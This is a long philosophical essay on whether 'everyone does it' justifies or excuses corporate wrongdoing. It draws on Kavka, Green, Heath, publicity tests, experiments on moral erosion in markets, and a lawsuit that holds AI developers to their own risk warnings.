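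There were 100 participants in each version. When traders were fully replaceable, 83 percent tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing, compared with 16 percent in the one-trade market and 32 percent in the three-trade market. The result was the same when Ziegler and colleagues filled a market with people of middling scruples, which suggests that it wasn't caused by a few unscrupulous traders taking over once nothing limited them. They also told some traders about an earlier session in which many people had kept trading, and others about a session in which few had. The traders who heard that others were active traded more, which is good evidence that believing others were active caused the increase.

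Competition by itself seems to have a much weaker effect than group decisions. In *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 45 research teams each designed an online experiment with a competitive condition and a control condition, and 18,123 people took part. In one design, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive condition they earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. Across all 45 designs, competition made behavior slightly worse, by 0.086 standard deviations. This means a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random person from the control condition about 52 percent of the time. On a roughly comparable scale, the effects of group decisions in the mouse and charity experiments were about 0.25 and 0.37.

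That contrast supports only limited conclusions. Huber and colleagues found that results varied widely between designs, and estimated that a single design chosen at random could plausibly show anything from a substantial harmful effect to a moderate beneficial one. The experiments on replacement use only a few designs, with students making choices about small sums. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir traced the moral decline in an earlier mouse experiment to repeated play, though markets had seemed to be the cause. Ziegler and colleagues avoided this problem by having people who decided alone repeat their choices as often as the traders did.

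### When a shared norm helps

People may be less willing to use the replacement argument when they agree that the act is wrong. *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*, a 2017 working paper, reported that participants did not use the argument at all when a social norm classed the selfish choice as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to choose selfishly if someone else could do so in their place. The published version (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) makes a weaker claim, that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm "can limit" the argument's influence.

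The results of Ziegler and colleagues give less reason to rely on norms. Their participants considered trading about equally inappropriate in all three markets, but most of them traded anyway when they were replaceable. The two results may be compatible. A trader who watches others cancel donations round after round learns that the norm isn't restraining anyone, and may stop feeling bound by it while still believing in it.

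Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tried to make sense of this disagreement in *Excuse My Behavior*, a survey experiment on 2,369 Germans. Participants chose, for example, between a flight from Munich to Paris and a train that cost €25 more but emitted far less carbon. A random fifth of them had one of their choices carried out, as either a cash payment or a donation to offset carbon emissions. Some participants also read that the plane would fly anyway and that someone else might take the seat. In the preliminary results, this raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points compared with people who read nothing extra. It had a similar but less certain effect on the choice of a cheap cotton shirt, and no clear effect on the choice of apples from New Zealand.

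The same sentence about the seat raised participants' estimates of how many others would fly by 3.7 points, but it did not significantly change how socially acceptable they thought flying was. For the flight, at least, the argument seems to have worked more by changing what people expected others to do than what they thought was right. If companies respond the same way, an industry code that everyone endorses may have little effect while each company expects its rivals to ignore it, and publishing credible figures on which companies comply might work better.

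## What if outsiders or honest rivals pay the price?

Even if following a rule would ruin a company, and its rivals would keep breaking the rule regardless, whether the company may break it too depends on who gets hurt. Its case is much stronger if it harms only those rivals than if it harms customers, neighbors or honest competitors.

### The elevator with and without children

In Kavka's elevator example, the two armed rivals endanger only each other. He argues that a defensive violation doesn't treat its victims unfairly if they are guilty of similar or worse violations. When he fills the elevator with children, he finds it debatable whether the rivals may keep aiming, but he doesn't conclude that they must lower their guns.

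Some invented numbers show why he might hesitate. Suppose a rival who lowers the gun first has a 30 percent chance of dying but ends the danger to everyone else. If both keep aiming, there is a 10 percent chance of a shootout, which would kill half the people in the elevator on average, so each person has a 5 percent chance of dying. Lowering the gun therefore adds 25 percentage points to the rival's own risk. If there is one child in the elevator, lowering the gun spares the child a 5 percent risk, and keeping it raised still seems defensible. With twenty children, keeping it raised would kill one child on average, and it is hard to see how either rival's safety could outweigh that.

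Most business cases affect someone besides the two rivals. Even the widget maker's bribe could cost taxpayers money, if the officials let the company recover it by raising the price of the widgets. To find a case that affects only the rivals, we might have to imagine two toolmakers that have promised not to copy each other's catalog photographs. If one starts copying, the other can copy back and harm only the company that broke the promise first.

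### Infant formula

In Green's infant formula case, the outsiders harmed are infants. A company sells formula in poor countries, where its competitors market theirs in ways that lead some mothers to give up breastfeeding and some infants to die. If the company doesn't do the same, it will lose a quarter of its revenue.

That is a serious loss. The pump maker in the earlier example would go from an annual profit of $200,000 to a loss of $50,000, and its savings would last ten years. The formula company might satisfy Green's first condition, or come close. But it clearly fails his second, on disproportionate harm to others, and that decides the case even if its sales forecast is exactly right. Shareholders can recover from a bad decade and employees can usually find other work, but an infant who dies can't be compensated.

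The company might reply that its own marketing would add no deaths, because its rivals would reach the same mothers. But Green would have the company judge its conduct as a public rule. A rule that let it use this marketing to save a quarter of its revenue would probably cover every formula company in the market, since they all face the same competition, and together those companies would cause all the deaths.

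Under Green's first condition, the company should look for alternatives to accepting its losses, such as pressing governments and competitors for marketing rules that bind everybody. Meanwhile, it could sell formula through clinics to mothers who can't breastfeed. If neither measure saves its revenue, it has to bear the loss or leave the market.

Green takes the lost revenue and the deaths as given, but the companies in the real dispute over infant formula had to estimate both. In the 1970s, critics accused Nestlé and other manufacturers of handing out free samples and sending saleswomen dressed as nurses to visit new mothers. A mother who used the samples could stop producing milk. She then had to buy formula, and might add too much water to make it last or mix it with dirty water. The manufacturers blamed poverty and poor sanitation for the deaths.

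In 1976 a Swiss court fined members of an activist group for defamation over a pamphlet called "Nestlé kills babies", but the judge also urged Nestlé to rethink its marketing. American campaigners began boycotting Nestlé the next year. In 1981 the World Health Organization's member states adopted a code under which companies should not advertise formula to the public or give mothers free samples. The code was only a recommendation to governments, and disputes over compliance have continued since. Still, it shows that industry-wide rules were a realistic goal, at least once the public was angry enough.

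Green's stipulations make the case easier than it was for a manager in 1975, who could honestly have doubted how many deaths the marketing caused. But that manager's company made money from the marketing while infants bore the risk, so this doubt was a good reason to investigate the death toll and a poor reason to continue.

### The wrong done to honest rivals

Unlike infants, honest competitors entered the market knowing they would sometimes lose business. A company has no complaint if it loses a million-dollar contract to a rival with a better pump. If the rival wins with a bribe instead, the company loses the same amount but can now object that the rival took advantage of its honesty.

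A simple model shows why Kavka thinks a company trying to escape free-riders becomes one itself. Ten beekeepers sell honey under a label that promises no added syrup. Customers can't taste the difference, but they hear rumors and pay more when more of the honey is pure, so each honest beekeeper adds 1 point to every beekeeper's profit, including their own. Staying honest costs a beekeeper 3 points, because syrup is cheaper than honey.

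| Honest beekeepers | Profit of each honest beekeeper | Profit of each cheat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | – |
| 9 | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

When the first beekeeper cheats, it earns 9 while the other nine earn 6. If a second beekeeper follows, its profit rises from 6 to 8, and the first cheat and the eight beekeepers that are still honest each lose 1 point. Eight of the nine points that others lose therefore come from beekeepers that did nothing to the second cheat, even though it may say that it is defending itself against the first.

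The second beekeeper was also in no danger. It earned less than the cheat, but its 6 points were far more than the zero it would have earned if every jar contained syrup. Kavka explains that a group can comply with a rule to different degrees. The rule may work best when everybody follows it and still work fairly well when a few don't. As long as it works, those who stop following it are taking advantage of those who continue.

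These figures leave out the customers, who pay for honey and get syrup. Kavka would count their loss too, as harm to bystanders.

### How compliance unravels

Each beekeeper who starts cheating gives the rest another reason to follow, which is the breakdown of mutual restraint that Kavka warned about. Once only three are honest, they earn nothing, which is no better than if the label had never existed. If one of them gives up, the last two lose money on every batch.

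Honest rivals therefore have the strongest complaint against a company that joins in the cheating early. The second beekeeper to cheat takes a point from each of eight honest ones, while the ninth takes a point from only one.

The model also supports the special duty Kavka places on leading companies. Suppose the second beekeeper to cheat is the best-known brand, and three others copy it. That leaves five honest beekeepers, whose profits fall from 6 to 2. The leader now earns 5, less than the 6 it would have earned by staying honest. A hobbyist with a market stall could have cheated without anybody noticing and kept the gain.

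Kavka bases the special duty on the damage to everyone else, so the duty would still apply to a leader that gained overall. It seems fair to ask more of such companies, since they can usually afford more. A small company can also be a leader in this sense. If a small beekeeper known for pure honey starts adding syrup, others may conclude that an honest business can't be profitable.

The leaders' duty doesn't excuse everyone else. A hobbyist beekeeper may be right that nobody will copy what they do, but if every small beekeeper reasons this way, the label will become nearly worthless even if the leader behaves perfectly.

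### Heath's market failures approach

Heath reaches similar conclusions about outsiders by asking why society lets companies pursue profit. He answers that competition for profit pushes prices towards the level where supply matches demand. Economists can prove that under ideal conditions the outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Endörfer and Larue (2024) explain in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that Heath thinks this benefit justifies an "adversarial ethic" under which companies may treat each other more harshly than ordinary morality allows. In *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, Heath limits this permission by distinguishing dealings in the market, where the logic of competition applies, from dealings inside a company, where people owe each other cooperation.

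The benefit disappears in a market failure, a departure from the ideal conditions that makes the outcome less efficient. A factory might save money by dumping waste in a river, so that people downstream bear part of the cost of its products. A seller might hide a defect and collect the price of a sound product. Both profit, but not in the way that was supposed to justify letting companies seek profit. Heath's central rule is that companies must not exploit market failures. Rauterberg (2016) describes managers who meet this ideal as "custodians of social efficiency" and thinks the ideal has dramatic implications for business ethics.

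A review of Heath's 2014 book, *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, lists the more specific duties he derives from this rule. Companies should minimize the costs they impose on third parties and reduce the gap between what they know and what their customers know. They should not seek tariffs, oppose regulation that would correct market imperfections, or erect barriers that keep new competitors out.

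The formula company would break the first two of these duties, because the mothers don't understand the risk and the infants aren't parties to the sale. The beekeepers who add syrup exploit their customers' ignorance. Heath's approach also explains why a company may take a rival's customers with a better pump but not with a bribe, since competition is supposed to produce better pumps.

Heath's rules give less protection to people who lose by fair competition. Endörfer and Larue imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings, and Bob, who grows a new blue variety. Buyers switch to blue apples, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves. There was no market failure, so nobody broke Heath's rules. Heath defends such losses by appealing to the benefits of competition as a whole, but in this example the buyers end up no better off. Endörfer and Larue argue that harm this severe is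 a strong reason to think the sales are wrong anyway. A welfare payment to Ann might be a better remedy than telling people which apples to buy, but Endörfer and Larue point out that paying for it would make somebody else worse off, which Heath had hoped to avoid.

### Do the duties hold when rivals ignore them?

Heath accepts that a company would soon go out of business if it were the only one following his rules. But he maintains, in a passage that Endörfer and Larue quote, that other people's failure to meet their obligations "does not undo the obligation for everyone else." He therefore thinks that companies have at most an excuse for matching their rivals' conduct, while Kavka and Green think matching is sometimes permissible.

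In *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, a short commentary for the *Business Ethics Journal Review*, Steinberg (2017) challenges the basis of these duties. Heath derives his rules from the conditions of perfect competition, but real markets never meet all of them. When some conditions fail, meeting as many of the others as possible doesn't necessarily produce the most efficient result. Steinberg concludes that we can't draw any substantive ethical guidance from Heath's approach.

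The second step relies on what economists call the general theory of the second best. Suppose a paint industry would make 100,000 cans a year if it had to pay for its pollution. It doesn't have to pay, so competing companies would make 150,000. But a monopolist controls the industry and makes only 110,000 to keep prices high. The market has two failures, monopoly and pollution, and their effects on production nearly cancel out. Breaking up the monopoly would remove one failure but move production further from the efficient level of 100,000 cans.

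Steinberg's argument concerns imperfect markets in general, including those where rivals misbehave, so it applies to matching that misconduct. In the earlier river example, a paint company that obeyed Heath's rule and stopped dumping could make the outcome worse, because it could lose its customers to dirtier rivals and the total dumped could rise from 1,000 barrels to 1,100.

But this doesn't permit the company to dump. If we can't tell from general rules whether restraint makes a market more efficient, we can't tell whether matching rivals does either. To defend itself with Steinberg's argument, a company would need evidence that its own dumping improved matters, the same evidence it would need for the replacement argument.

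Heath had already discussed the second-best problem in his 2014 book. He answered it by looking at individual exchanges instead of the whole economy. He argued that every voluntary exchange makes both sides better off, and that markets have proved their worth through many such small gains. His rules can then serve as rough guides to which profits are illegitimate. Endörfer and Larue reply that this test allows too much. A monopolist who overcharges for a medicine still leaves its customers better off than if they couldn't buy it at all, so the exchange passes Heath's test even though it exploits a market failure.

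They also doubt that a company can always tell when it is exploiting one. The efficient amount of pollution in a river may be more than zero, because people downstream might accept some of it in return for cheaper goods. To find that amount, the company would need to know how much everyone minds the pollution, and it can't learn this from an imperfect market. That objection is strong for small amounts of a mild pollutant, but much weaker for the formula company, which doesn't need such a calculation to recognize that infant deaths are unacceptable.

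Another possible reply, which matters more for the "everybody does it" defense, is that the rules may need weakening where there are "significant compliance problems". Heath suggests that this can happen repeatedly, with the ideal standard replaced by a second-best one, then a third-best one and so on. Endörfer and Larue object that he doesn't explain which problems justify each step. A duty not to dump could become a duty to dump no more than one's rivals do, and then a duty to stay below whatever level the industry reaches next year. If companies' unwillingness to comply is enough to lower the standard, Heath's approach could end up permitting business as usual.

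It is also uncertain what kind of efficiency the rules should promote. Heath took up this question in a 2019 article in the same journal, "Is the 'Point' of the Market Pareto or Kaldor-Hicks Efficiency?" A change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do so. Suppose a factory gains $10 million by dumping waste that costs its neighbors $6 million. If it pays them nothing, the dumping is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement but not a Pareto improvement, because the neighbors are worse off. The Kaldor-Hicks standard could therefore allow companies to harm outsiders whenever the profits were large enough. The Pareto standard protects outsiders but is hard to apply to a real economy, where nearly every change in prices hurts somebody.

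Endörfer and Larue conclude that Heath's rules lose their moral force when following them can't produce an efficient market. That seems right if efficiency is the only reason for the rules. But people downstream have a complaint against a company that poisons their water, even if its rivals also dump waste and the rest of the economy is inefficient.

Endörfer and Larue's own proposal fits this better. They would let companies make any deal that benefits both sides, as long as they don't discriminate on grounds such as race or sex and don't exploit market failures that foreseeably cause significant harm. A company must be able to justify a burden to each person who bears it. Workers might reasonably accept some harmless air pollution in return for good jobs at a steel mill, but a company can't justify an infant's death to the child's parents by saying that its competitors also give out free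 samples. Although the proposal is only a sketch and doesn't settle what a company may do when restraint would put it out of business, it doesn't require companies to know the efficient level of anything.

Even a company that can't afford to stop a practice alone can do the lobbying that Heath requires. Silver and Garofalo point out that lobbying is unlikely to cost enough to put a company at a competitive disadvantage. A formula company might honestly say that it would lose a quarter of its revenue by giving up free samples on its own, but it could hardly say that asking the government to ban them for everyone would cost it as much.

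## Could the company admit the practice openly?

A formula company that asks the government to ban free samples while still handing them out will probably have to explain itself in public. Green thinks its ability to do so affects whether handing out the samples is morally acceptable.

### What counts as public

A company that says "it's no secret" may mean that people know the practice is common in its industry, that it has disclosed its own part in the practice, or that its reasons would hold up if everyone heard them, even if nobody ever does. Green's publicity test concerns only the last of these, the company's reasons.

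In Kavka's Italian tax case, officials and companies all knew that companies understated their profits, but no company wrote on its return that the figure was half the true one. A company could still pass Green's test, because its case for understating profits depends on what the officials already expect. Lockheed's president, by contrast, defended his company's payments in print, but this doesn't show his reasons were good.

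The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) distinguishes general knowledge, which each person has, from mutual knowledge, where each person also knows that the others have it. Suppose every patient in a city knows that drug companies pay for doctors' holidays, but thinks that few others know. The patients stay silent because they expect no support, so the companies can't treat their silence as acceptance of a convention.

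### Judging a secret act by a public rule

*When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* cites the philosopher Bernard Gert's 1988 book *Morality* for the publicity test, but the idea is much older. *Publicity in morality* (2010), which defends the requirement that moral rules be suitable for public acknowledgment, notes that people now associate the idea mostly with Rawls, who traced it through Baier to Kant. Kant wrote in 1795 that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with publicity.

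Gert's version starts by describing the act using only its morally relevant features. It then compares what would happen if everyone knew such acts were allowed with what would happen if everyone knew they weren't.

Suppose an equipment maker secretly pays a hospital's buyer $20,000 to win a contract. A rival has offered the same bribe, the two companies' machines are equally good, and losing the contract would put the equipment maker out of business. If nobody finds out, the payment seems to do little harm, because the hospital would have bought from a briber anyway.

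Suppose 10 of the country's 200 hospitals have a corrupt buyer. If everyone knew that suppliers were allowed to pay bribes in these circumstances, buyers at other hospitals might start asking desperate suppliers for money. If buyers at 30 of them did, the rule would have corrupted purchasing at 30 more hospitals to save a few suppliers. The secret payment causes none of this, but Green would still count these effects of the rule against the payment.

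The estimate of 30 could be wrong, and someone who expected only one more buyer to ask might allow the bribe. Gert accepts that impartial people who know all the facts can sometimes disagree about whether to publicly allow a violation. The test therefore won't settle every case, but a company that uses it has to defend an estimate of how other people would respond.

Rawls's work suggests a further difficulty for the equipment maker. Rawls held that people should be able to apply principles of justice with the information they have and check whether others are following them. He was writing about the basic institutions of a society, but the same concern applies here. A hospital can't see its suppliers' accounts, so it couldn't tell a supplier facing closure from one that merely wanted the contract, and in practice many other companies could use a rule meant for desperate ones.

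### Choosing the wording

A company can make the test easier to pass by describing its conduct vaguely. It could say publicly, "We do what is necessary to protect our employees' jobs," but not, "We will pay the buyer $20,000 on Tuesday." However, a specific plan can fail the test without being wrong. Police can't announce the date of a raid, for example, and that doesn't make the raid unjust. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Kant's test excludes too much if principles have to be very specific and too little if they can be very general, and nothing in the test determines how general they should be.

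Gert's first step helps with this because it requires the description to include whatever matters morally. The equipment maker can't leave out the bribe, but it can leave out the day of the week. Likewise, the police can publish a policy of unannounced raids without giving dates.

Another suggestion, from the legal philosopher David Luban, is that when publicity would defeat a plan, this is a sign of injustice only if the plan would fail at least partly for morally justifiable reasons. Announcing the raid would defeat it because the criminals would run away, whereas announcing the bribe would defeat it because the hospital's board would rightly step in.

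### Sidgwick's case for secrecy

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that secrecy could sometimes make an act right. As a utilitarian, he judged conduct by its effects on everyone's happiness, and he saw that an exception to a moral rule might do good if it stayed rare but great harm if it spread. If publicity would spread it, people should make the exception in secret. On this view, the equipment maker's bribe might be permissible because nobody hears of it.

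Sidgwick thought some exceptions could be allowed openly. He compared lying with celibacy because he thought either would be disastrous if everyone took it up. Society can openly permit celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway, but if it openly permitted people to lie whenever they liked, their reluctance to lie would fade once they thought it legitimate.

Business practices differ in the same way. A regulator could openly let an airline keep flying a noisy old plane if newer planes burn so much less fuel that other airlines will replace theirs anyway. Bribery is more like lying, since the belief that it is wrong does much to prevent it.

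Sidgwick made a concession that weakens his argument in business. He accepted that in a community of enlightened utilitarians, nobody could justify lying while agreeing that it would be harmful for others in the same position to lie, because they would have no reason to expect the others to behave differently. Competing suppliers aren't enlightened utilitarians, but they face similar pressures and can work out the same strategy. If ten suppliers each decide that one secret bribe will do no harm because nobody will copy it, all ten will pay bribes.

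### What openness changes

Actually disclosing a practice sometimes removes the wrong altogether. If the beekeepers who add syrup print "30 percent syrup" on their jars, they end the deception, which was nearly all that was wrong with the practice. Customers can then pay less or buy from someone else, and the honest beekeepers no longer suffer from rumors about what is in the jars.

Other harms continue even when the company discloses them. Suppose a smelter releases lead dust over a small town, as its competitors do elsewhere, and posts each day's emissions at the factory gate. This helps parents, who can keep their children indoors on bad days, have their blood tested, complain to the company, or campaign for a legal limit. But even if staying indoors cuts the children's exposure by 40 percent, they still take in the rest, and their families have to reorganize their lives around the smelter.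 Families who know about the lead but can't afford to move haven't agreed to be exposed to it.

Kant observed that a ruler with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans, so he didn't claim that a principle must be just because someone can announce it. The same could be said of a smelter that employs half the town. It might announce its emissions without losing any workers or customers, and it would still have to meet Green's separate limit on harm to others. Disclosure could even make its position worse, because the company could no longer say it didn't know how much lead it was releasing.

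### Can disclosure spread a bad practice?

A company that openly admits to a practice also risks advertising it. Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, looked for this effect in 2,376 announcements between 1997 and 2008 in which American companies corrected accounts that had overstated their income. After such an announcement, other companies in the same industry or metropolitan area were more likely to start manipulating their own accounts, often the same part of them.

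The effect appeared when the company making the correction was large, when it announced the correction in a press release, and when the manipulation was relatively mild. It did not appear when the SEC took action against the company or shareholders brought a class action. It was also absent from 2003 to 2005, just after Congress tightened the rules on financial reporting, and there was some evidence that it later returned. Kedia and colleagues suggest that managers learned from the announcements how to manipulate accounts and how mild the consequences might be.

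More recent work casts doubt on this. Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026), in *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, reproduced the result but found that it depended on how the earlier study had measured key variables. With better measurement, other companies had mostly been manipulating their accounts at the same time as the company that confessed, and they became less aggressive after its announcement. On average, 2.6 years passed between the start of the misreporting and its disclosure, and a competitor that started during those years can't have been copying a public confession.

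The newer result seems more reliable, since it explains the older one. But neither study quite fits a company that says "we do this, and we are justified." A company that corrects its accounts admits they were wrong, while one that defends a practice tells its competitors that a respectable company finds it acceptable, which might encourage them more than a correction would.

A study of ordinary people also found that drawing attention to wrongdoing can backfire. In *The Curse of Good Intentions*, Cheeseman and Peiffer (2021) showed residents of Lagos, Nigeria, one of five messages about corruption or the fight against it. The residents then played a game for real money in which they could offer a bribe. The messages mostly failed to discourage bribery, and some increased it.

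The increase was concentrated among people who already thought corruption was widespread. Among the rest, most of the messages had no effect, but one that linked corruption to residents' taxes made them less likely to bribe. Cheeseman and Peiffer think the messages backfired by reinforcing the belief that everybody is corrupt. Researchers disagree about how often such messages backfire, and results from households playing a game may not apply to companies with lawyers. Still, managers who believe that all their rivals cheat resemble the people whom the messages made more likely to bribe.

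If competitors would copy a practice once they heard the company's defense of it, that is a reason against the practice as well as against announcing it. A company that matches its rivals and keeps quiet about it doesn't escape this objection, because the publicity test applies whether or not anyone finds out.

The risk of imitation affects how a company should disclose the practice. A company that has been evading emissions tests can admit this without publishing the software settings that fooled the inspectors. It can say which competitors don't cheat, if it knows, so that nobody takes its confession as proof that everybody does. If the findings of Kedia and colleagues hold up at all, it also matters whether competitors see the company face consequences.

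### Asking for a ban while matching

Green holds that a company that adopts its rivals' practice should still press for reform, and that it may do both only if it is candid about the practice. The company's own defense supports reform. If it adopted the practice because refusing alone would ruin it and achieve nothing, that gives it no reason to oppose a rule that would bind its rivals too.

Candor matters because lawmakers and customers rely on what the company tells them. Suppose a clothing company campaigns against factories that lock their fire exits while secretly buying from one. Shoppers may choose its shirts because they think it avoids such factories, and lawmakers may underestimate how common locked exits are. The company also gains a reputation for restraint, which hurts competitors that pay more for safer factories. A candid company would say that it buys from such a factory,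 explain why it can't yet afford to stop alone, and promise to stop when the law requires its rivals to stop too.

*Making the Ideal Real* finds support for candor in Kant. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that we may sometimes sidestep the moral law when dealing with evil. *Making the Ideal Real* replies that we should deal with evil by being open about the principles we act on, and that this openness makes moral progress possible. The clothing company's admission could help modestly by giving lawmakers evidence and letting competitors know that it would support a common rule.

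A company that admits the practice isn't hypocritical, if hypocrisy means pretending to be better than one is, though critics will still call it that. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes a similar position on driving. According to class notes on his *It's Not My Fault*, he thinks that individuals have no moral obligation to avoid driving a gas-guzzling SUV for fun, but that they might be justified in publicly condemning wasteful driving. So a person can oppose a general practice without first giving it up.

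The parallel is weaker for the clothing company, because one car makes almost no difference to the climate, while a single locked exit can kill a hundred workers. Admitting the practice would answer the charge of pretending, but it would not address the workers' complaint. The company is also in a poor position to blame its rivals for buying from the same factory, though it can say that the law should stop all of them, itself included.

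Critics may also doubt that the company means what it says, since it risks little by supporting a ban that will never pass. They can check the terms of the ban it supports. A ban that takes effect next year and covers the company's existing suppliers would burden the company itself, while one that exempts existing contracts for ten years would mostly burden newcomers. They can also check whether the company's trade association is quietly lobbying against the ban.

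Candor is hardest when the practice is illegal. An American exporter that announced it was bribing a minister, and asked Washington to stop its rivals from doing the same, would be confessing to a crime. Companies in this position could report their payments anonymously to a trade body that published only the total. This would inform lawmakers, but honest bidders still wouldn't know who had cheated them, so it falls short of the candor Green asks for. An exporter unwilling to confess can still lobby for stricter enforcement, but in Green's view it must stop paying bribes first.

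## Does common practice reduce blame or punishment?

When prosecutors catch an exporter paying bribes, it may admit that paying was wrong but ask for leniency because its rivals paid too. It might mean that it didn't realize such a common practice was wrong, that it could hardly have resisted the pressure, that prosecutors unfairly singled it out, or that its accusers do the same thing. Ignorance and pressure affect how much blame the exporter deserves. Unfair selection and hypocritical accusers don't, though they may affect who should blame it and how.

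### When the wrong was hard to see

People can usually learn that an act is wrong from their parents, the law or their neighbors' disapproval. In *Responsibility and reproach* (1989), Cheshire Calhoun discusses the wrongs that feminists criticize, many of which are part of accepted social practices. She argues that when few people criticize such a practice, those who take part have trouble seeing that it is wrong, and they aren't blameworthy. A personnel manager in 1955 who promoted only men, as every other firm did, might be an example.

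Calhoun still thinks it is sometimes reasonable to reproach people who have an excuse. If nobody reproaches the manager, other managers won't learn that the practice is wrong, or that changing it is a duty rather than a matter of taste. This seems right for companies too. A company that is publicly scolded for something its whole industry accepted may deserve less blame than the scolding implies, but it can't use the same excuse again.

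Michele Moody-Adams is more skeptical of the excuse. In a 1994 article on culture and responsibility, she argued that people who seem unable to see a common wrong have often chosen not to know what they can and should know, which she calls affected ignorance. *Willful Ignorance* (2017) quotes her view that the widespread tendency to such ignorance is "the main obstacle to moral progress in social practices."

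In business, this kind of ignorance is easy to arrange. A sales director can tell a foreign agent to do whatever it takes, then ask for a single invoice with no details, and so never learn about the bribes. If every director in the industry does the same, none of them will know about the bribes, though each could have found out by asking for receipts.

Some blameworthy ignorance is less deliberate. *Vice, Blameworthiness and Cultural Ignorance* (2017) argues that people can be to blame for ignorance that their whole culture shares, but usually not because they knowingly did wrong to bring it about. Intellectual vices offer another explanation. A complacent manager may assume that a customer's complaint is mistaken because no respectable company would do what the customer describes.

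Holly Smith (1983) describes three traditional views of how much ignorance excuses someone who is at fault for being ignorant. Suppose a toymaker cancels a safety test on its paint in January, as its competitors do, and unknowingly sells poisonous toys in June. On the "conservative" view, its ignorance is no excuse for the sales. On the "moderate" view it is a partial excuse, and on the "liberal" view a full one. But even on the liberal view, the toymaker is still to blame for canceling the test.

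### Companies that warned of the danger themselves

Calhoun's excuse depends on a lack of criticism, so a company that has publicly warned of a danger can't say that nobody could see it.

AI developers are an obvious example. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five of them, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the developers' own words. It quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." According to the complaint, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. It also cites a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover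 a catastrophic AI incident.

A developer might reply that it foresaw the danger in general but missed a particular fault, just as a bank can warn its customers about fraud for years and still be fooled by a new scheme. This may be a fair excuse, but it depends on what the developer knew, not on what its rivals were doing. A company that expects serious accidents also has more reason than most to search for faults.

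Holding companies to their warnings could discourage them from giving any. But a developer that understood the danger and hid it would also have deceived the public, and one that avoided finding out would be guilty of affected ignorance. A company that warns people deserves some credit for giving them a chance to protect themselves, but that doesn't entitle it to ignore its own warning.

### When refusing was hard

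People who do similar wrongs don't always seem equally to blame. The philosopher Erin Kelly starts from this difference in *What Is an Excuse* (2018). One plausible explanation is that doing the right thing is much harder for some people than for others.

Two loan officers at the same bank might approve the same reckless loan. One would have been fired for refusing and then lost the right to stay in the country. The other was a year from a comfortable retirement and didn't want an argument. Both acted wrongly, but most of us would blame the first officer less. Common practice adds to the pressure, because if every bank lends recklessly, an officer can't escape by moving to another bank.

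The excuse that refusing was hard usually helps employees more than it helps companies. Directors have more freedom to change a policy than the people who carry it out, and they often created the pressure themselves. If a board pays its sales staff only for the contracts they win and fires anyone who misses a target, the staff can use this excuse, but the board can't use it for the pressure that it created.

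A company that narrowly fails the ruin test may still deserve some leniency. The pump maker that would have lost 30 percent of its sales couldn't justify paying bribes, but it was under more pressure than a company that would have lost 2 percent, so it seems fair to blame it somewhat less.

Studies by Tyson and by Huber and colleagues suggest that competitive pressure is rarely irresistible. They used small or hypothetical temptations, so real companies may find honesty harder. Even so, a company that says nobody could have resisted has to explain any rival that did. One honest competitor of similar size, with similar customers and debts, would seriously weaken its case.

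### Unfair selection and hypocritical critics

A driver who is ticketed for going 80 miles an hour when all the cars around him are also going 80 will feel unlucky. But he was speeding, and the police could make things fair by ticketing everyone else too, which would not reduce his fine.

Companies have a slightly better complaint about being singled out, because punishing one competitor helps the others. If a regulator fines one of five paint companies that pollute a river $5 million, the other four may use their advantage to take its customers, and the river may be no cleaner. This is a good reason to act against all five at once. It may also be a reason to let the first company pay in installments until the regulator penalizes the others, but it doesn't make that company less guilty.

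A regulator may also have a good reason to start with one company. That company may have done the most damage or left the clearest evidence. It may be the industry leader, in which case Kavka would say it had a special responsibility not to set a bad example. A company has a much stronger complaint if the regulator chose it because its owner had criticized the government.

A company may also argue that its critics have no standing to blame it because they do the same thing. The philosopher Angela Smith distinguishes judging that someone is culpable from actively blaming them, which includes resenting or reproaching them. Hypocrisy seems to affect only the reproach. A paint maker that dumps solvent has little standing to reproach a rival for doing the same, but it may be right that the rival is poisoning the river.

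The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that critics can lose their standing to condemn a wrong by helping to cause it, as well as by committing the same wrong themselves. A clothing brand that has pushed a factory's prices too low to cover safety repairs has little standing to condemn the factory for skipping them, even if the brand's own offices are safe.

Neither reply works against people who had no part in the wrong. A family that drinks from a river can blame every company that dumps waste into it. If a whole industry follows a harmful practice, its members may be in no position to blame one another, but most of the people they harm can still blame them.

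### Why common acts seem less wrong

People tend to judge common acts less harshly, so companies may get leniency whether or not they deserve it. Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) tested this tendency in nine experiments, reported in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. They varied how common altruistic and selfish behavior was among people interacting in a group, and asked participants how moral each seemed. Participants tended to judge a behavior as more moral when it was more common.

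People can judge a selfish act less harshly when others do it too, even if the harm is the same. In a typical public goods game, four players each have $10, which they can keep or put into a pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. A player who keeps the $10 costs each of the other three $5, whether everyone else contributes or nobody does. So if observers judge that player less harshly when others are selfish too, it isn't because the player did less damage.

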